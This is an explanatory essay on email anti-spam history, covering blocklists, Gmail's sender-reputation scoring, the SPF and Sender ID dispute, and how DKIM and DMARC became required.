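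"Blacklists suck", one of the boxes on the mock rejection form, expressed a real grievance. In *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto* (2014), Hearn wrote that blocklist operators had become "judge, jury and executioner" over other people's mail. Many bulk mailers didn't think they were spamming, and without a clear definition of spam, nobody could settle whether they were. Hearn still thought the lists worked better than rules about wording, because a listing destroyed something the spammer had paid for.

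Botnets, another of the form's objections, let spammers send mail from other people's IP addresses. *Slicing Spam with Occam's Razor* (Fleizach, Voelker and Savage, 2007) reported that the vast majority of spam came from hijacked machines, which spammers used to get around blocklists. Blocklist operators responded by listing whole ranges of home connections, reasoning that a home PC should send mail only through its provider's server. Many internet providers volunteered the ranges themselves. In Hearn's experience, botnets sent enormous volumes of spam, but it was the easiest kind to filter. The lists also blocked hobbyists who ran mail servers at home.

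### Why a score needs a verified name

IP addresses are a poor basis for sender reputation. Several organisations may send from one address, so one customer's spam spoils delivery for the rest, and an organisation that changes provider loses its good reputation. A domain name stays with its owner, but a spammer could forge ebay.com, benefit briefly from eBay's good reputation and damage it.

SPF and DKIM made it possible to check a sender's domain name. SPF is a DNS record of the servers allowed to send mail for a domain, and DKIM is a signature that the domain attaches to each message. Word to the Wise's *Authentication*, a set of notes from an email consultancy, describes DKIM's original purpose as letting receivers track reputation by domain instead of by IP address.

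Spammers can verify their names too. Barry Shein, who runs The World, an early internet provider, recalled in *SPF/DKIM/DMARC et.al* (2025) that he raised this with a speaker at MIT's 2003 spam conference. The speaker agreed, but said it would all work because reputation systems would follow. Spammers adopted the checks quickly. Virus Bulletin's *Mapping the email universe* reported in 2005 that six times as much spam as wanted mail passed SPF, so anyone who took a pass as a sign of good mail would have let in mostly spam.

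eWeek argued that such spammers were playing into the filters' hands, which seems right, because a spammer who verifies a name gives the filter a name to remember. SPF's main promoter agreed. Wong, in *Meng's White Paper on Sender Authentication Deployment*, included advice for spammers, who were to publish SPF records, stop forging random domains and buy their own.

### Gmail's score

Taylor (2006), in *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service*, described how Gmail put this into practice. Few domains had SPF records or signatures at the time, so Gmail also guessed from a machine's IP address whether it was likely to belong to the domain. According to Boston Linux & Unix's *Gmail's spam filtering* (2007), a reader's summary of the paper, Gmail could tie about 74% of non-spam and about 40% of spam to a domain. A successful check therefore cut the odds that a message was spam only by about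 half, as much as a word with a spam probability of 0.35 would in a Bayesian filter, so Gmail had to get the rest of its evidence from the domain's sending history.

That record was a score from 0 to 100, roughly the percentage of the domain's mail that was good. Gmail calculated it from the filter's verdicts on past messages and from users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam", giving the clicks much more weight. For a made-up example that ignores the extra weight, suppose a domain sends 10,000 messages and the filter marks 1,000 of them as spam. Users mark 700 of those as not spam and report 200 that the filter let through. That leaves 500 spam messages, so the domain scores 95.

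Gmail kept the score as a moving average, so old mail gradually stopped counting. If each day's figure made up a fifth of the new score, a domain's score would fall from 95 to 76 after a day in which a hijacker sent nothing but spam from it.

Gmail then compared the score with two cut-offs, for which Boston Linux & Unix gives 5 and 80 as examples. With those values, Gmail classified mail from domains scoring below 5 as spam and mail from domains scoring above 80 as legitimate. It sent only mail from the domains in between to a statistical filter. A user's own earlier decisions about a sender seem to have overridden the general score.

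Most domains were easy to classify. *Email blackmail is unnecessary* (Buchheit, 2007), a blog post by Gmail's creator, quotes Taylor's finding that spammers' domains had reputation scores clustered around 0, while other domains clustered more loosely between 90 and 100. eBay scored 98.2. Many of the messages in the middle came from legitimate bulk senders with poor habits.

Taylor argued that domains with scores near 0 must be spammers, because otherwise users would have unmarked their mail and raised the score. This is the weakest step in the paper. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen admitted in *The War Against Spam* that a large number of users hardly ever look in the spam folder. Users can report spam that reaches their inbox, but few will see an honest sender's mail in the spam folder and unmark it. The filter's own decisions also affect the score, so a mistake can reinforce itself.

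Some better evidence on false positives comes from outside Google, though not much. For one survey, researchers subscribed to large numbers of legitimate newsletters and counted how many failed to reach the inbox. Virus Bulletin's *Gmail slashes spam FPs* (2006) reports that Gmail's figure fell from 44% to 2.97% in one quarter, while Hotmail's was 18.2%. The drop came soon after Taylor's paper, but the 44% was a "freak peak", so sender reputation can't explain much of the drop's size. The method still spread, and by April 2009 most large providers were using it, according to MAAWG (2009), an industry group that works on email abuse.

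### What spammers tried next

Reputation scores take time to form, and spammers tried to finish sending before they did. Gmail's first system took hours to recalculate scores in batches, so Google had to replace it with one that updated them continuously. Hearn thought even three minutes would be too slow. Speed matters because a spammer has to recover the cost of a domain before filters block it. With the invented figures from earlier, a million messages earn $5, so a $10 domain pays for itself only if two million messages get through first.

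Gmail also began to score other features of a message, such as the domains in its links, and let bad scores spread between them. If an unknown IP address sent a message with a known spam link, the address got a bad score too, and a new link in its next message then looked suspicious. A spammer who changed everything except one small detail therefore got bad scores for the new features as well.

Spammers and filter makers came to fight mainly over links, because a spammer with something to sell has to lead buyers to a shop. Spammers tried breaking links into pieces for readers to reassemble, but few readers managed it. They bought cheap domains in bulk until the reputation of entire domain endings, such as .cc, collapsed. Then they moved to free blogs and link-shortening services, where other people's good reputation protected them.

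Taylor and colleagues noted that spammers had started to send from free mail services, whose messages pass SPF and DKIM and come from a reputable domain. Hearn (2014) explained in *Hashing entries in a transparency log* that receivers score the domain, not the individual user, so a spammer with 100,000 Gmail accounts damages Gmail's reputation. Spammers also used free accounts to mark their own mail as "not spam". Google therefore had to filter account signups as well as incoming mail. Hearn measured success by the black-market price of a thousand Gmail accounts, which roughly quadrupled from about $25.

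### Gmail's complaint limits

In 2024 Google began enforcing published limits on complaints. Its *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as anyone who sends close to 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Google counts messages from subdomains toward the main domain's total, and a sender who meets the threshold once remains a bulk sender permanently.

Google requires bulk senders to verify their domain and make unsubscribing easy. They should also keep the rate at which users report their mail as spam, which Google calculates daily, below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. For 5,000 messages a day, that means fewer than five reports, and never fifteen or more. Delivery suffers above 0.1% and gets worse from 0.3%. Senders above 0.3% also can't get Google's help with delivery problems ("mitigation") until their rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven consecutive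 days.

These limits are strict, since people also report newsletters as spam when they signed up for them and grew tired of them. The unsubscribe rule exists partly because a reader who can't easily leave a list is more likely to report it.

### New and small senders

A new sender has no record, which engineers call the cold-start problem. Hearn said a provider has to let some mail from unknown senders through to find out whether they are spammers. Many providers let it through slowly. Word to the Wise describes providers that limit how fast an unproven sender can deliver mail while they decide whether to trust the sender. Others put the first messages in the spam folder and wait to see whether recipients move them out, but Taylor and colleagues said recipients hardly ever do this.

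Bulk senders get through this stage quickly, but small ones may never finish it. By a common rule of thumb, about 3,000 messages without a complaint are enough to be reasonably sure that a sender's true complaint rate is below 0.1%. A shop that mails 5,000 Gmail users reaches that number in a day. A family server that sends Gmail twenty messages a day needs five months, and one mistaken spam report would put its complaint rate for that day at 5%.

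Robinson faced the same problem with rare words, which had too little history to score reliably, so he started them from a neutral guess. A filter can give one word a neutral score and judge the message by its other words, but a provider must decide whether to deliver a message from an unknown sender. If most new servers belong to spammers, an honest sender's new server starts with a reputation based mostly on theirs.

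In a comment on Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (2026), Sean Kamath, who runs two small servers for family, reported that Google usually marks their mail as spam and that Hotmail says they are on a blocklist. Berezin replied that the blocklist is almost always Microsoft's internal one. Microsoft has a form for requesting removal, and it does remove small senders when the process works, but the form's location keeps changing and requests sometimes get no reply or a canned one. Google's FAQ offers escalation only to bulk senders that meet every requirement, which, read literally, excludes a family server.

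These are anecdotes, and the people who comment on articles about mail servers are likely to be the ones with complaints. But nobody outside the providers can measure how often they misfile mail from small servers.

### Who holds the mailboxes

As more mail goes to a few providers, their decisions matter more. In *Who's Got Your Mail?*, Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2021) identified the mail providers of 93,538 domains that stayed among the million most popular from 2017 to 2021. They looked up each domain's MX record, then examined the greeting and security certificate of the server it named to check who ran it. Berezin measured about 659,000 popular domains in July 2026, mainly by matching the names in their MX records against a list of known providers.

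| Measurement | Google | Microsoft | Own server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, June 2017 | 26.2% | 7.9% | 11.7% |
| Liu and colleagues, June 2021 | 28.5% | 10.8% | 7.9% |
| Berezin, July 2026 | 21.8% | 16.8% | 22.4% |

The last row is based on different domains and methods, so it doesn't mean that Google shrank or that people went back to running servers. A company can give Google's server a name under its own domain, and Berezin's method may then count the company as running its own server. In Berezin's series, which goes back to 2016, the share of domains with their own server fell from 44.6% to 22.4%, the same trend as in the other study.

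Berezin describes the combined 38.6% as the share of inbound mail, but it is a share of domains. Counting domains understates the concentration in one respect, because gmail.com counts as one domain despite having an estimated 1.5 billion users (Patringenaru, 2021, *Who's Got Your Mail?*, a university article about the earlier study). Popular domains are also unrepresentative. DNS Archive's *State of Email DNS 2026* (2026) covered 30 million zones and found that about three-quarters of domains were hosted outside Google and Microsoft, mostly small sites whose mail came bundled with their web hosting.

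These figures don't show that filtering drove people to the big providers. Convenience, security and price would explain much of the move. But reputation favours large providers, because a provider with more mail and more users marking it as spam or not spam learns faster, and its customers send from servers that every other provider already knows.

### The providers' reply

People on the filtering side argue that the earlier arrangements were worse. When five large American internet providers planned to charge businesses for guaranteed delivery, Buchheit pointed out that a good reputation costs a charity or a startup nothing. Spamhaus says reputation systems consider only whether recipients want the mail and whether the sender has verified its name, not the sender's business model. Hearn thought Gmail's definition of spam, "whatever our users say spam is", had ended the political fights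 over blocklists.

Hearn's claim is only partly true. Users' clicks did replace the opinions of a few maintainers, which is an improvement, but Google still decides how much each click counts, what to do about users who never click, and where to set the cut-offs. It also keeps most of this secret. Taylor and colleagues defended the secrecy with an example. Sorting the spam folder by how suspicious each message looked would help users find misfiled mail, but spammers test messages on their own accounts and could use the order to see how close they were to getting through.

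The argument is strong for the filter's workings but weaker for a sender's own score. Google already shows bulk senders their complaint rates through Postmaster Tools. Taylor hoped for something broader, a third-party reputation service that everyone could use. A SpamAssassin developer who replied to Buchheit was eager to use Google's data. In 2025 Shein compared email with credit scoring, where lenders pay for a vast shared infrastructure, and complained that nobody had found the money to do the same for mail. Borrowers in the United States can also read their credit reports and dispute entries, while the owner of a small mail server usually learns of a bad score when someone doesn't reply.

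## Why did SPF spread while Sender ID died?

Domain reputation depends on verified names, and SPF (Sender Policy Framework) was the first widely adopted way to verify them. In CircleID's *2004* (2004), the software architect Yakov Shafranovich traced SPF to RMX, a proposal that the German engineer Hadmut Danisch published in early 2003. Microsoft promoted a similar system, Sender ID, which used the same kind of DNS record and usually gave the same result, but hardly any domain owners published records for it.

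### How the check works

Suppose Alice's provider publishes this TXT record (a free-text entry in DNS) for example.org:

`v=spf1 mx ip4:192.0.2.0/28 include:mailer.example.net -all`

The first term marks the text as an SPF record. The next three list the permitted senders: the servers that receive mail for example.org, the sixteen addresses from 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.15, and the servers that a newsletter company, mailer.example.net, permits in its own record. The final "-all" matches every other machine, and the minus sign means "fail".

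When a machine connects to Bob's server and gives alice@example.org as the envelope sender, Bob's server looks up the record for example.org. It compares the machine's IP address with each term from left to right and stops at the first match. Alice's server, at 192.0.2.5, is one of the sixteen addresses, so it passes. A hijacked PC at 203.0.113.7 matches nothing until "-all", so it fails. If the record ended in "~all", the PC would get a softfail. The current standard, *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email* (Kitterman, 2014), defines a softfail as a weak statement that the machine is "probably not authorized". Receivers should not reject mail for a softfail alone, and even after a fail, each receiver decides what to do.

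A record may use at most ten terms that require further DNS lookups. In the example, "mx" and "include" count as two, and any such terms inside the newsletter company's record count as well. A record over the limit produces an error instead of a verdict.

Bob's server can finish all this before it receives the message itself. But SPF checks only the envelope sender, which Bob never sees, so a fraudster can put his own domain on the envelope, pass SPF, and write a bank's address in the From line. DMARC later fixed this problem.

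### Why forwarding breaks it

Bob also has a university address, bob@example.edu, which forwards to example.com. When Alice writes to it, the university's server receives her message from a permitted machine, so SPF passes. The server then forwards the message to Bob's provider with alice@example.org still on the envelope, so that any failure notice reaches Alice. Bob's provider doesn't find the university's IP address in example.org's record, so SPF fails for a genuine message.

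Even professionals found it confusing how forwarding affects SPF. In September 2004 a member of a North American network operators' mailing list insisted that forwarding software puts its own address on the envelope, and several others corrected him. Mailing lists do that, so their messages pass SPF, but simple forwarding keeps the original sender's address.

SPF's supporters proposed that forwarders change the envelope too, using the Sender Rewriting Scheme (SRS). The university's server would replace Alice's address with something like SRS0=hash=time=example.org=alice@example.edu. The message would then pass SPF, because the university's server is allowed to send mail for example.edu. Failure notices would go to the university, which would extract Alice's address and forward them to her. The hash and the time stamp stop spammers from inventing such addresses to make the university relay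 their mail.

People who travelled caused a similar problem. In the LWN discussion *Blocking forgeries and spam with SPF*, zone (2003) pointed out that users sent mail through whichever server was handy, at work, at a cybercafe or at a friend's house. A domain owner would have to publish a softfail record until all of them had learned to use the domain's own server. Filters could not treat SPF results very strictly until many domains had moved their users over.

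### The critics and their replies

David Woodhouse of the Linux company Red Hat told domain owners not to publish SPF records and receivers not to check them. Woodhouse (2005), in *Why you shouldn't jump on the SPF bandwagon*, a page submitted to the Federal Trade Commission, argued that SPF rested on a false assumption, that mail from a domain always arrives directly from that domain's servers. SRS would make the assumption true only if every forwarder in the world installed it, including those with no interest in SPF. Woodhouse expected "a porcine implementation of RFC1149" to come first. (RFC 1149 is a joke standard for carrying internet traffic by pigeon.)

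Woodhouse also thought that SPF gave receivers the wrong kind of information. They needed a reliable sign that a message was forged so that they could reject it, but because of forwarding, an SPF check could justify only a result of "valid" or "unknown". Woodhouse preferred digital signatures such as Yahoo's DomainKeys, which survive forwarding because they travel with the message.

Another essay on Woodhouse's reading list objected that SPF would let internet providers stop customers from sending mail under their own addresses through anyone else's servers. It also questioned the adoption figures. SPF's promoters boasted that 10,000 domains had published records, but publishing one takes a few minutes and does nothing unless receivers check it. Many supporters went quiet when asked whether their own servers checked SPF records.

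John Levine took a narrower view in *SPF Loses Mindshare* (Levine, 2005). He thought SPF was fine for a receiver that already knew which domains it wanted mail from, if those domains sent all their mail from fixed servers. Companies that send newsletters for other businesses fit this description, and AOL used SPF to keep track of their addresses. Levine said SPF failed too often to be useful for other mail. The internet provider Earthlink had just withdrawn its SPF records, although SPF's author, Meng Wong, had helped set them up.

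In a reply under Levine's article, Daniel Golding argued that standards bodies had too often waited for perfect solutions and that SPF was at least available. Another supporter, who signed as "wayne", had surveyed every .com domain the month before and found 1,112,298 with SPF records, of which 650,548 ended in "-all". A critic suspected that many of them belonged to domain squatters. Wayne checked and found that about 303,000 of the strict records contained only "-all", which declares that the domain sends no mail.

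Those 303,000 records serve a purpose that the critics had mostly overlooked. A domain that sends no mail has no mail that forwarding could break, so its owner can forbid everyone from sending under its name without blocking anything genuine. The worry about forwarding was justified for the other 347,000 or so strict domains. Their owners were asking receivers to reject some genuine mail, and many probably didn't know it.

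### Did spammers adopt it faster?

In August 2004 the email security company CipherTrust reported that spammers were adopting SPF faster than legitimate senders. It had checked about two million messages sent to its customers between May and July, and only about 5% came from domains with a valid SPF record, according to LinuxSecurity. eWeek reported that this 5% contained 38% more spam than legitimate mail.

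CipherTrust's figures don't support such a strong conclusion. The 5% comes to about 100,000 messages, roughly 58,000 of them spam and 42,000 legitimate. But there was far more spam than legitimate mail overall. If four-fifths of the two million messages were spam, close to the 82% that Cormack and Lynam found in X's mailbox, then about 3.6% of spam and 10.5% of legitimate mail came from domains with records, making legitimate mail about three times as likely to come from such a domain.

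The advantage did not last. In June 2005 another security company, MX Logic, examined 17.7 million messages and found that 9% came from domains with SPF records. Spammers' domains made up 84% of these, according to MSPAlliance. That is about spam's share of all mail, so having a record no longer distinguished good senders from bad.

One supporter on the SPF discussion list dismissed the CipherTrust study because the company sold a competing product, and said that rejecting messages that failed SPF had cut spam on their own servers by 50% to 80%. This can't have been typical. If only one message in twenty came from a domain with an SPF record, rejecting every fail could remove at most 5% of messages. A better defence was that SPF was meant to verify senders, which CipherTrust itself accepted in comments to TechNewsWorld. But some of SPF's promoters had told the public that it would reduce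 spam.

### What Sender ID changed

Microsoft announced its own proposal, Caller ID, in early 2004 and soon merged it with SPF to form Sender ID. The main difference was that SPF checked the envelope sender, while Sender ID checked an address from the headers, which it called the "purported responsible address". *Purported Responsible Address in E-Mail Messages* (Lyon, 2006) describes the procedure. In simplified form, the receiver looks for four headers in order (Resent-Sender, Resent-From, Sender and From) and takes the address in the first one it finds. It then checks whether the connecting machine may send mail for that address's domain.

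For a message sent directly from Alice to Bob, Sender ID usually checked the From address, which Bob could see. Banks wanted this check because fraudsters were forging their names in the From line. But a fraudster could add a Sender header with his own domain, and Sender ID would check that domain instead of the bank's. Few mail programs displayed the Sender header. Lyon warned that a mail program should not mark a message as authentic unless it also displayed the address the receiver had checked.

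Sender ID didn't solve the forwarding problem either. It needed forwarders to add a Resent-From header, but automatic forwarders didn't do this and existing standards didn't call for it.

Sender ID receivers also reused records that domain owners had written for SPF. Suppose a shop hires a newsletter company, which puts its own domain on the envelope and the shop's address in the From line. SPF checks the newsletter company's record, so the shop has no reason to list that company's servers in its own. Sender ID would check the shop's record, not find those servers, and fail the newsletter. The IETF's steering group attached a warning to Lyon's document that people who relied on such records might lose valid messages.

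### MARID and the patent licence

In March 2004 the IETF formed a working group called MARID (MTA Authorization Records in DNS; an MTA is a mail server) to produce a single standard by August. The group closed on 22 September without producing one.

The members disagreed from the start about which address to check. Some thought a defence against forgery was pointless unless it checked an address the reader sees. Others wanted to check the envelope address, so that a server could refuse a message before receiving it. On 24 August, Microsoft (2004) disclosed that it had applied for patents that anyone implementing Sender ID would probably infringe. The applications were not yet public. Microsoft offered a licence without fees.

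The objection was therefore to the licence's terms, not its price. Apache Software Foundation's *DEPLOY* (2004), an open letter of 2 September, refused to put Sender ID into any Apache software, including SpamAssassin, under those terms. Anyone who receives an open-source program may change it and pass it on with the same rights. Recipients could not pass on Microsoft's licence, so each new distributor would have to ask Microsoft for one, which would also reveal competitors' plans to the company. The licence covered only software that followed the specification exactly, while open-source licences allow any change. Two days later, Debian's *DEPLOY* (2004) announced that Debian, a volunteer-made version of Linux, could not ship Sender ID either and would have to remove it from any program that included it.

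On 11 September, the chairs of the MARID working group concluded in *co-chair judgment of consensus related to last call period* (2004) that the group should not ignore Microsoft's patent claims. They also concluded that members could not describe the claims because they had not seen the applications. The chairs therefore advised against working on any alternative that the patents might reasonably cover.

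Accounts differ on whether the licence caused MARID to close. Shafranovich called the letters from Apache and Debian a major factor. Ted Hardie, the IETF official responsible for the group, wrote in October that the patent dispute was a symptom of the disagreement over checking the header address. If the members had agreed on that, he argued, they would have looked for ways to live with the licence, but opponents instead used it as a reason to drop the approach. The official notice, IESG's *WG Action* (2004), supports Hardie, since it puts the technical disagreement first, but Hardie was also defending his own decision. The technical split probably would have stopped the group from meeting its deadline even without the licence dispute, and the licence removed the chance of a compromise.

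The notice recommended trying the rival proposals in practice. Levine approved, telling InternetNews' *IETF Shutters E-Mail Working Group* that "no one has actually tried out SPF or Sender ID or anything else". At a Federal Trade Commission summit in November, Microsoft had AOL's endorsement and a supporting letter from 25 large email companies and internet providers. Wong also signed the letter, which split SPF's supporters.

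### What the surveys found

In April 2006 the IETF published both methods as experiments and asked the mail community to watch them for two years. *Resolution of the Sender Policy Framework (SPF) and Sender ID Experiments* (Kucherawy, 2012) reported the results after six years, and includes three surveys of the DNS records that domains had published. SPF records begin with "v=spf1", and records written specifically for Sender ID begin with "spf2.0".

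| Survey | Domains | "v=spf1" | "spf2.0" | Stored as TXT | Stored as the new SPF type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, most visited sites | 1,000,000 | 39.6% | under 1% | 39.8% | under 1% |
| Trusted Domain Project | 278,353 | 53.9% | under 3% | 56.4% | 1.0% |
| Hotmail | 100,000 | not given | not given | 46.2% | under 1% |

In Cisco's survey there were about 75 SPF records for every Sender ID record. Accuracy can't explain much of that gap. The Trusted Domain Project, which develops open-source mail software, ran both checks on about 150,000 messages and got the same verdict on more than 95% of them. Microsoft's Hotmail compared them across billions of messages and found agreement about 80% of the time. Some of this agreement was automatic, because the two methods checked the same address in at least half of the mail. Agreement also doesn't mean that either verdict was right, and a 20%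 disagreement rate at Hotmail is large. But Kucherawy found no data showing that either method was noticeably more accurate in use.

SPF mostly kept a lead over Sender ID that it already had. The two similar methods competed for the same domain owners over the same six years, which made this a natural experiment, but nobody assigned domains to one or the other. In MX Logic's sample from June 2005, before the experiment began, 9% of mail came from domains with SPF records and only 0.14% from domains with Sender ID records.

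The figures also understate how much receivers used Sender ID. The surveys counted the records that domain owners published, but a receiver could run the Sender ID check on an ordinary SPF record, and nobody could see from outside which check a receiving server ran. Because an SPF record could serve both checks, an owner who had published one had little reason to publish a second for Sender ID. CipherTrust (2004) announced rising "Sender ID" adoption among Fortune 1000 companies based on their SPF records.

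The effect of the patent licence is harder to judge. Kucherawy concluded that a shortage of software had not decided the outcome. But one list had 13 programs that supported Sender ID, all commercial, while SPF had six programming libraries and 22 mail servers with built-in support, some of them free. This is exactly the difference we would expect from the objections to the licence. Most likely, SPF won because its records were already in place, and the licence kept Sender ID out of the free software that might have helped it catch up. With only one contest to study, we can't separate the effects of the licence, SPF's head start and Sender ID's technical faults.

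The surveys do allow one cleaner comparison, between two ways of storing the same SPF record. Wong and his colleagues had used the existing TXT type because in 2003 it was hard to get the IETF to create a new one. DNS experts disapproved and eventually got SPF its own type. The contents were identical, so patents and accuracy played no part, yet hardly anyone switched. Among a million domains, Cisco found 6,627 using the new type, and all but 24 of those also had a TXT record.

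Kucherawy gives four reasons why the new DNS record type didn't replace TXT. Some DNS servers and firewalls dropped requests for types they didn't recognise. Many of the web pages where people edit their DNS records didn't offer the new type. TXT was working, so domain owners saw no reason to switch. Finally, the transition plan mistakenly let domains publish either type, so a sender using only the new one and a receiver checking only the old one could both follow the rules, yet the receiver wouldn't find the sender's record. The 2014 SPF standard dropped the new type, and in February 2020 the IETF's *Moved to Historic* retired Sender ID's method of choosing an address.

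### One signal among several

SPF survived the forwarding problem mainly because large receivers did not treat a failed check as proof of forgery. *SPF Beyond the Standard* (Ashiq, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study of 22 popular mail providers, of which 20 checked SPF and only 10 enforced the result. According to the standard itself, legitimate mail may fail the check and spam may pass it.

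An SPF pass doesn't prove much by itself either. A filtering engineer at Microsoft reported that 94% of the mail that passed SPF was good, but so was 87% of the mail from domains with no record. These figures cover only mail that had already survived Microsoft's IP blocklists, 90% of which was good. A copy of SpamAssassin with a spam threshold of 5 points scored the email announcing the standard, RFC Editor's *RFC 7208 on Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains* (2014). It subtracted 1.9 points for the words in the message and 0.001 for passing SPF.

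Woodhouse was right that SPF could only report "valid" or "unknown" and that forwarders would not all install SRS, but wrong to think these limits made SPF useless. A receiver that knows a message is validly from example.org can apply that domain's reputation, and can fall back on its other evidence when the check fails. Publishing a record also took the domain owner almost no effort, and no one else had to act first.

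SPF records were easy to publish, which also led to careless ones. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck, 2025) analysed a 2023 scan of 12.8 million domains and found SPF records on 56.5% of them, and on 60.2% of the million most popular. Only 2.9% of the records contained errors or rules with no effect, but 34.7% of the domains allowed more than 100,000 IP addresses to send their mail. Much of this broad permission comes from "include" terms that admit a hosting company's entire network. A spammer who rents a server there may be able to pass as any of the company's other customers.

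The limit of ten lookups causes a different kind of failure. Ashiq and colleagues found that 6.5% of about 55 million SPF records exceeded it, and that 84% of those included the records of two hosting companies, Hostgator and Bluehost. Most of the owners had presumably copied the line their hosting company told them to use. Others had changed mail providers and left the old provider's servers in the record.

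Organisations with more at stake don't always do better. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) measured 129 organisations in March 2026 and found that 12% had no SPF record and another 27% had one ending in a softfail. The study counted softfail as a weakness, though many owners choose it deliberately to protect forwarded mail. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) found some fault in email authentication, such as an SPF record over the lookup limit, at 84% of 915 operators of critical services in Chile.

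Telling owners about the faults helped only a little. Two weeks after Czybik and colleagues emailed 111,951 operators, 3.3% of the faulty entries had been corrected. Owners rarely notice a problem on their own, because their mail usually still arrives. Many receivers don't reject mail over a faulty record, and some don't apply the limit of ten lookups. SpamAssassin allows 20, and Rspamd, another popular filter, allows 30.

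## How did DKIM and DMARC come to be required?

SPF fails when someone forwards a message, and it checks only the envelope sender. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) addressed the first problem by attaching proof of origin to the message itself. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) addressed the second by comparing that proof with the From address. Both were optional for years, and most domain owners ignored them. In 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring them from anyone who sent bulk mail to their users.

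### How DKIM works

DKIM grew out of DomainKeys, the Yahoo scheme that Woodhouse preferred to SPF. In May 2007, Allman, Callas and four other engineers set out the first standard in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*. The six worked for Yahoo, Cisco, Sendmail and PGP Corporation.

Unlike PGP and S/MIME, DKIM doesn't require users to manage keys. A domain can use one key for everyone's mail, servers sign and check the messages, and the public key is published in DNS.

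Suppose a bank at bank.example hires a mailing company to send notices to its customers. The company makes a pair of keys, keeps the secret one and gives the public one to the bank. The bank publishes it in DNS under m1._domainkey.news.bank.example, where "m1" is a label that lets one domain have several keys. For each message, the company's server then does the following:

1. It computes a hash of the body.
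2. It chooses which headers to protect. From must be one of them, and Subject and Date usually are.
3. It hashes those headers together with the body hash and signs the result with the secret key.
4. It adds a new header containing the signature and the details needed to check it.

The new header looks roughly like this:

`DKIM-Signature: v=1; a=rsa-sha256; d=news.bank.example; s=m1; h=from:to:subject:date; bh=...; b=...`

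The "d" tag names the signing domain, "s" is the key's label, "h" lists the protected headers, "bh" is the body hash and "b" is the signature. Bob's server uses "d" and "s" to find the public key. It hashes the body it received, compares the result with "bh", and checks "b" against the headers. If Bob's university forwards the message without changing it, the signature still passes, because the calculation doesn't depend on which machine delivered it.

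*DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011), the current version of the standard, describes a signature as a way for a domain's owner to claim "some responsibility" for a message. The signer need not be the apparent author, so a fraudster can write the bank's address in the From line and add a valid signature from his own domain. He can also leave the message unsigned, and Bob's server can't treat a missing signature as proof of forgery unless it knows that the bank signs everything.

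### PayPal's private arrangement

PayPal solved that problem by telling the mailbox providers directly. Its work with Yahoo began in 2006, according to dmarcian's *The Evolution of Email Authentication*. On 4 October 2007, Yahoo and eBay, which then owned PayPal, announced that Yahoo Mail would block unauthenticated messages claiming to come from eBay or PayPal (eBay, 2007).

According to ClickZ's *In War on Phishing, eBay Completes Journey to Total Authentication*, the arrangement took so long because eBay and PayPal first had to make sure they authenticated every outgoing message, not just the vast majority. A company that sends a million messages a day and signs 99% of them would lose 10,000 genuine ones daily once Yahoo began to block unsigned mail. Large companies send mail from many places, such as billing systems, regional offices and outside agencies, and may not have a full list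 of them.

Google made a similar arrangement with PayPal in 2008. Spam Resource's *Where did DMARC come from?* (2012) quotes a claim that at one point the two arrangements blocked 200,000 phishing messages a day on average. (Phishing is fraud by messages that imitate a trusted sender, usually to steal passwords or money.)

Separate agreements with mailbox providers worked for PayPal because it was a favourite target of phishers and large enough to get the providers' attention. If 1,000 companies and 20 mailbox providers used the same method, they would need 20,000 agreements.

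### Why ADSP failed

The IETF had already tried to replace such agreements with a public record. Under ADSP (Author Domain Signing Practices), a proposed standard from 2009, a domain owner could state in DNS that it signed all its mail. With the strictest setting, "discardable", the owner also told receivers to discard any mail without a valid signature from the domain.

Crocker (2013) asked the IETF to retire ADSP after four years of almost no deployment. John Levine (2013), who co-wrote the standard, agreed in *Last Call*, calling it "basically an experiment that failed". The official notice, IETF's *Change the status of ADSP (RFC 5617) to Historic* (2013), also described harm caused by ADSP. Some well-known domains had published "discardable" while letting their users join mailing lists. When those users posted to a list, other subscribers' servers rejected the messages, and the list software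 treated the subscribers' addresses as dead and removed them.

Domain owners had little reason to publish a record first, because they gained nothing until receivers checked for it, and receivers had little to check until owners published. Owners also risked losing genuine messages, and ADSP gave them no way to find out which ones would disappear. According to IETF's *Last Call* (2013), one objector pointed out that both free and commercial programs supported ADSP, so a shortage of software was not the obstacle.

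### What DMARC added

PayPal started organising a general version of its arrangement in 2010, and the group published a specification on 30 January 2012, according to its *History*. *DMARC Announced Ten Years Ago* (2022) names fifteen founding organisations, including mailbox providers such as AOL, Gmail, Hotmail and Yahoo Mail, and senders such as PayPal, Facebook and Bank of America. dmarcian, which sells DMARC services, estimates that DMARC covered about 60% of the world's consumer inboxes by the end of 2012. A domain owner who published a DMARC record therefore got some protection immediately.

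The bank in the example takes part by publishing a TXT record at _dmarc.bank.example:

`v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:reports@bank.example`

DMARC uses the results of SPF and DKIM but adds a requirement, called alignment, that the domain verified by SPF or DKIM must match the domain in the From address. A message passes DMARC if either SPF or DKIM passes with alignment. Under "relaxed" alignment, the default, the two domains need only belong to the same organisation, so news.bank.example matches bank.example. "Strict" alignment requires identical names. The current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), reports that nearly all domain owners have found relaxed alignment sufficient.

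The domain owner uses the "p" tag to tell receivers how it would like them to handle messages that fail. With "none", the owner expresses no preference. With "quarantine", the owner considers such mail suspicious, and receivers usually put it in the spam folder. With "reject", the owner considers failure a clear sign that someone is misusing the domain. Receivers may decide otherwise in every case.

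The "rua" tag gives an address for reports. Participating receivers normally send a daily summary of the machines that sent mail under the domain's name, how many messages each sent, and whether they passed. For example, the bank's first report might list 40,000 passing messages from the mailing company, 12,000 failing messages from hijacked PCs, and 300 failing messages from a forgotten server in the mortgage department. The bank could then fix that server before asking receivers to reject mail that fails. Finding and fixing such servers had held up eBay and PayPal, which had to do it without reports from the whole internet.

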